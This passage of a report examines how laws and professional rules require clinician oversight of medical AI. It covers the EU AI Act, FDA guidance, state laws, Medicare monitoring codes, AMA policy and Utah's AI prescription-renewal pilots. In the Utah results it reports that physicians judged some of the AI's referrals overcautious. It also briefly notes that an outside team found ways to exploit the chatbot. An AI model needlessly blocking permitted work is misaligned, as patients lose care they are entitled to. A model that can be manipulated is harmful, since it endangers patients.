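- The parties are jointly liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave that party to recover the rest from the others. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the clinician may still end up with too large a share.
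- The hospital compensates the patient first and then seeks repayment from the developer if the model was faulty.
- The developer states that clinicians may rely on the output for a defined task, and answers for errors within it. Hardian recommends such claims where there is enough evidence that the product is safe.

Having the hospital pay first seems best when the cause is unclear. The hospital chose the software, designed the workflow and holds most of the records, and it has bargaining power with the developer that the patient and the cardiologist lack. The main drawback of this arrangement is that a hospital worried about costs might press doctors to follow the AI. A developer's promise that doctors may rely on its product suits narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays, better than decisions that depend on what the patient wants.

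All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to reconstruct the decision. The hospital would need to keep the AI's output, the software version, the data it received, what the clinician saw, how long they had and what the patient told them. Without the note of the phone call, for example, a reviewer could not tell a cardiologist who ignored the woman's vomiting from one who never had time to ask.

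## What laws and professional rules require

Courts usually judge a clinician's decision after it has harmed someone, but other rules set out in advance what clinicians, hospitals and developers must do when AI contributes to care. Most of these rules concern review, supervision or authority, and only a few require anyone to talk to the patient.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in any medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale, as Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*.

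Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Breaking the rules on these systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

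These duties cover most of the conditions for meaningful oversight that van de Sande and colleagues proposed, but the Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs. A hospital could train the dashboard doctor, authorise her to reject any output, and still give her only one minute per patient. A regulator might argue that this falls short of the "necessary support" the Act requires, but Shojaei and colleagues found that guidance on human oversight remains limited.

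The duty concerning automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

The Act requires supervision and authority, but it doesn't require a clinician to review each medical output. Developers and hospitals can match the oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Shojaei and colleagues apply the Act to software that reads prostate scans. When the software is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its answer becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists read only the remaining scans. The researchers treat the Act as regulating this arrangement rather than forbidding it.

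For most AI systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It contains no similar rule for diagnoses or treatments.

An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, also postponed the deadline for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems for uses that count as high-risk in themselves, such as triage of emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. Dennstädt and colleagues, who wrote before the change, give August 2026 as the deadline. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

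Until 2028, the main EU law on medical devices that use AI is the older Medical Device Regulation, in which Shojaei and colleagues found little about human oversight. The AI Act's human oversight duties, in Articles 14 and 26, could change before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where those articles would not apply to them directly.

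### The FDA's test for decision support

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision support from the FDA's rules on medical devices in 2016, and the agency explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
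- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient, in preventing, diagnosing or treating illness.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The last condition concerns the clinician's involvement. The FDA expects developers to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what evidence supports it. They should also tell the clinician about gaps in a particular patient's data. If a decision is urgent, the clinician may not have time to review this information, so software for emergencies generally remains a regulated device.

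In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, partly because it thought a single answer would encourage automation bias. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change may weaken protection less than it seems to, because in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses did more harm than a single diagnosis when the first suggestion was wrong.

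To qualify for the exemption, software must let a clinician review the basis of its recommendations, but the FDA does not check whether they do. A cardiologist could ignore the explanation every time without affecting the software's exemption. Software that fails the test counts as a medical device and may need FDA authorisation, but it does not have to involve a clinician more. Even an autonomous system such as IDx-DR can obtain authorisation.

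### State laws on treatment

US states license health professionals, so they can regulate how clinicians use AI even when the FDA has no objection to the software. Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025 and covers therapy.

Under the Illinois law, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. The professional may use AI for administrative work and, subject to some consent conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

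The law therefore requires contact, review and authority. The ban on therapeutic conversations with AI does the most to secure contact, because therapists have to talk to clients themselves to treat them. The ban makes sense for therapy, where conversation is much of the treatment, but a similar ban would be harder to justify for heart failure, where an AI that asks about breathlessness every morning may detect trouble sooner than a monthly appointment.

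The ban also prevents Illinois therapists from offering an AI conversation to clients who would prefer one or who would otherwise wait months for help, and it does not guarantee that a human therapist is available.

A Texas law that came into force in September 2025 allows clinicians to use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment if they act within their licence, tell patients they are using it and review the records it creates. A doctor could meet the review requirement by reading and signing the records, as long as the review satisfies the state medical board's standards for records.

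### Medicare's rules on remote monitoring

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays separately for setting up a monitoring device, supplying it, and managing the patient's treatment based on the readings. To bill for managing treatment, a practice must have at least one live conversation with the patient or their carer that month. This rule on contact is unusually clear, but it is a condition of payment and does not tell clinicians how to treat patients.

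The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, calls this conversation "interactive communication". It must take place in real time and at least by voice, so text messages do not count. A conversation with an AI agent would not count either, because Medicare pays for the time of a clinician or clinical staff.

Before 2026, a practice could bill for managing a patient's treatment only if it spent at least 20 minutes a month on the work. A new code pays for 10 to 19 minutes and still requires the live conversation. Another new code covers devices that record data on 2 to 15 days out of 30, whereas Medicare previously required at least 16. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), too few people answered the surveys used to price these services, so CMS based the new payments on those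 for existing codes.

The shorter codes could suit AI that summarises readings, since a clinician may need less than 20 minutes to review a stable patient. But the ten minutes can include time spent reading data, and Medicare sets no minimum length for the conversation. A nurse could phone the woman with heart failure for one minute on the third of the month. The cardiologist could then double her diuretic on the twentieth without anyone calling her again, and the practice could still bill for the month.

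Practices have not always provided the full service. National Law Review's *The Remote Monitoring Reckoning* (2026) describes two reports by the health department's Office of Inspector General. In 2024, the inspectors found that about 43% of monitored patients had not received all three parts of the service, and that some companies had cold-called people to enrol them. A year later, they found that some practices had billed for patients with whom they had no established relationship.

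### What Medicare will require from 2027

In July 2026, CMS proposed three new conditions for remote monitoring (CMS, 2026). Practices could monitor only established patients, would have to hold an initiating visit when monitoring began, and would no longer be paid for monitoring by the staff of outside companies. At the visit, the clinician would have to discuss the plan, decide whether monitoring was appropriate and record the patient's consent, according to National Law Review's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*.

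CMS adopted all three conditions in the final rule that it released on 4 November 2026, but delayed the one on staff. National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* gives the details:

- **Initiating visit, from 1 January 2027.** The clinician who bills for the monitoring must first discuss it with the patient face to face, in person or by video. The visit may cover other matters too.
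- **Established patients, from 1 January 2027.** Medicare already limited the monitoring of measurements such as weight and blood pressure to established patients. The limit now extends to therapeutic monitoring, which covers matters such as pain and whether patients take their medicines. A patient who has had the initiating visit counts as established.
- **Directly employed staff, from 1 January 2029.** Medicare will pay for the time of clinical staff only if the practice employs them directly. They may work elsewhere, under the billing clinician's general supervision.

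The clinician responsible for the monitoring must personally speak to the patient at the initiating visit, but not on the monthly call. In the heart-failure example, the cardiologist could ask the patient at this visit how she weighs herself, which drugs have made her faint, and whether she would accept disrupted mornings to stay out of hospital. He would then have her answers when the first alert arrived.

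However, CMS does not limit the time between the visit and the day the device is switched on, and it requires no new visit when the patient's condition changes. Patients whose monitoring began before 2027 do not need a visit. A cardiologist might therefore act on an alert in November using what a patient told him in January, before she developed another illness.

The employment rule concerns supervision more than contact with patients. CMS argues that a billing clinician cannot properly supervise staff who work for another company and have little connection to the patient or the care team. That may often be true, though an outside nurse who phones a patient every week may know her better than an employee who has never called. Small practices may also be unable to hire their own staff. TechTarget's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* reports warnings from providers and patient groups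 that some would close their programmes.

CMS has not defined a "direct employee", so hospitals that employ nurses through an affiliated company do not yet know whether they comply. It has promised guidance before 2029. Practices may still buy devices and software, including software that analyses trends, from outside companies.

CMS also declined to set outcome-based guidelines for remote monitoring. In TechTarget's article, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Center on Healthcare calls the changes a "cautionary tale" about paying for the volume of services. A practice earns the same for a call that prevents a kidney injury as for one in which the patient reports no problems.

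### The American Medical Association's policies of June 2026

Professional bodies can ask for more than the law requires, but they cannot fine a hospital that ignores them. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted several policies on AI. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* presents AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions autonomously, and calls for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care.

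Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates also told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI. These laws would require such tools to work within a physician-led team at the treating physician's direction, have auditable evidence that they are safe and effective, and preserve continuity of care. Delegates also asked for a study of whether and how to license AI that performs clinical functions, so the AMA has not ruled out such licensing.

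The phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" requires the physician's authority but could allow different amounts of contact with the patient. A cardiologist might agree a dosing plan with a patient and let software carry it out, or she might authorise the software for every patient in the clinic without discussing it with any of them.

An existing AMA policy is more specific about review. Tyroch (2026) reproduces it in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution proposed to the AMA's private-practice section. Under the policy, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be able to intervene in a medical decision or override the AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier a physician should apply their own judgement. Patients should also be able to ask for further review by a licensed clinician.

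The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This excludes a nurse practitioner who manages diabetes every day and an endoscopist who has lost the ability to find growths unaided. To apply the definition seriously, hospitals would have to test their physicians with the software switched off.

Tyroch's resolution would have gone further than the June policies. Under it, the AMA would have drafted model laws barring AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care, and would have opposed independent licences for AI "providers".

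### The World Medical Association's statement

The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, adopted its current statement on AI in Porto in October 2025. The statement endorses the principle of a "physician in the loop", under which a licensed physician has the final say over decisions that AI informs and remains responsible for the patient's care. Its requirements mainly concern physicians' authority and accountability. It also treats the relationship between patient and physician as central to medicine, but it does not specify when a physician must speak to a patient before following an AI's recommendation.

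That flexibility is understandable in a statement for countries with very different numbers of doctors. But it means a physician who approves treatments for patients she has never met could claim to follow the principle.

### Utah's exception for prescription renewals

Some rules let AI do work that the law normally reserves for clinicians. Utah allows companies to test AI under contracts in which the state agrees not to enforce certain laws. For its pilot with Doctronic, the state agreed not to apply its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as the company followed the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

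Doctronic's chatbot may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that it also may not renew pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injections. Before each renewal, the chatbot must check for side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and ask whether the medicine still works. It must refer a case to a physician if the answers conflict or the case is complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

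The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for Doctronic's prescription renewals. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Doctronic may move to the next phase only after showing consistent safety in the current one.

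The later phases remove physician review without reducing patients' contact with physicians, because the reviewing physician does not normally talk to the patient even in the first phase. Contact comes from a separate requirement that a physician evaluate each patient at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth. For a patient whose blood pressure has been stable for years, that appointment probably matters more than having a physician who does not know her approve each renewal. It is less useful if she develops a side effect in the months between appointments and does not recognise it.

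### What the Utah results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) describes the results the state released from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9%. They judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

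For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought the referral unnecessary |

Physicians therefore thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the AI had referred 193 of these, or about 75%. Without review, the other 65 prescriptions would have gone out before anyone obtained the missing information. Not all of these would have harmed a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate.

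The results are weak evidence on whether the AI could safely work alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. Knowing the AI's recommendation may also have made them more likely to agree. A better test would have physicians interview a random sample of patients themselves and decide whether to renew each prescription before seeing the AI's recommendation.

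After three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians had approved every prescription, so this is reassuring only about the AI and its reviewers together. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most benefits later.

When the pilot launched, the AMA's John Whyte warned that using AI without physician input posed serious risks to patients and clinicians. Physician groups worried that the AI would miss subtle signs or drug interactions, and that people with addictions would manipulate it. An outside team did find ways to exploit the system, but the state says hard limits prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs.

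In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. The state refused, saying physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review answers the board's concern about the first phase, but not its objection to what would follow. Utah later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay.

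It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. The company considers its work medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts consider the software a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought authorisation.

### Utah's newer pilots

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. The first is Nolla's acne app. In the second, August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults after checking for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. In the third, Expect Fitness will use a questionnaire to diagnose pelvic floor problems in women and draft exercise plans. At least initially, licensed clinicians will review the output of all three before it reaches patients.

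The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight.

Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even when no clinician wrote or checked them first. A pharmacist or patient who sees the name could reasonably assume a clinician chose the medicine. If the AI chose it alone, the label should include that fact and how the patient can reach the clinician.

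### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

Updoc's FDA-cleared insulin system uses AI more narrowly. A clinician sets the patient's blood-sugar target and dose limits, and the software guides adjustments within them. A clinician does not have to approve each change, but the software cannot change the target or exceed the limits.

This arrangement requires authorization in advance. The clinician can also be directly involved by asking about the patient's meals, work, previous episodes of low blood sugar and willingness to inject before setting the target. If the clinician applies the same settings to everyone, the patient gets the clinic's standard plan with no discussion of what suits her. The FDA can assess whether the software stays within the limits a clinician sets, but clearance does not show that the clinician chose them well.

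Software is well suited to insulin dosing, but the clinician still needs to know about changes that make the old limits unsafe, such as vomiting or a new kidney problem. A system that asks about these changes and pauses until a clinician responds would be safer than one that relies only on blood sugar.

### The federal Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise it.

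The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse, as a version from 2023 did. The bill does not require a clinician to contact the patient or review each prescription, so any such protection would have to come from the state or the FDA. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced their own bills to license AI medical services.

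### Which rules a signature can satisfy

The rules differ most in whether they make anyone speak to the patient:

| Rule | Involvement required | Must someone speak to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Supervision and authority | No |
| FDA exemption for decision support | An opportunity for review | No |
| Illinois law on therapy | Contact, review and authority | Yes, to provide therapy |
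| Texas law on AI in diagnosis and treatment | Review | Yes, but only to disclose the AI, which can be done in writing |
| Medicare's monthly management codes | Contact and supervision | Yes, at least once that month |
| Medicare's initiating visit, from 2027 | Contact | Yes, before monitoring begins |
| AMA policies | Review and authority | Not before each decision |
| World Medical Association statement | Authority and accountability | Not before each decision |
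| Utah's renewal pilot | Review, then supervision | Yes, at regular intervals |
| Updoc's insulin system | Authority over targets and limits | Not before each dose |

The Texas law and the first phase of Utah's pilot come closest to requiring only a signature, because both depend on a clinician approving something on a screen. The AI Act requires more, since a hospital must train and support the people who oversee the AI, but the hospital can comply fully without any of them meeting a patient. Illinois' law and Medicare's initiating visit do the most to keep clinicians engaged, because both require a clinician to take part in a conversation.

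Even these two rules do not ensure that the conversation informs a particular decision. The cardiologist could see the woman in January, have a nurse phone her each month, and double her diuretic in June without asking whether she was vomiting. To prevent this, a rule would have to link contact with the patient to the decision, for example by requiring a call before anyone acts on a recommendation to change a high-risk drug. It could allow an exception when the patient and clinician had already agreed what to do, as in the version of the example where the call added nothing.

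A rule requiring clinicians to talk with patients would be harder to enforce than one requiring a signature. Software automatically records who approved an order and when, but an inspector would need call records or the patient's account to know that a conversation took place. Even a record of a ten-minute call would not show whether the clinician asked anything that could have changed the dose.
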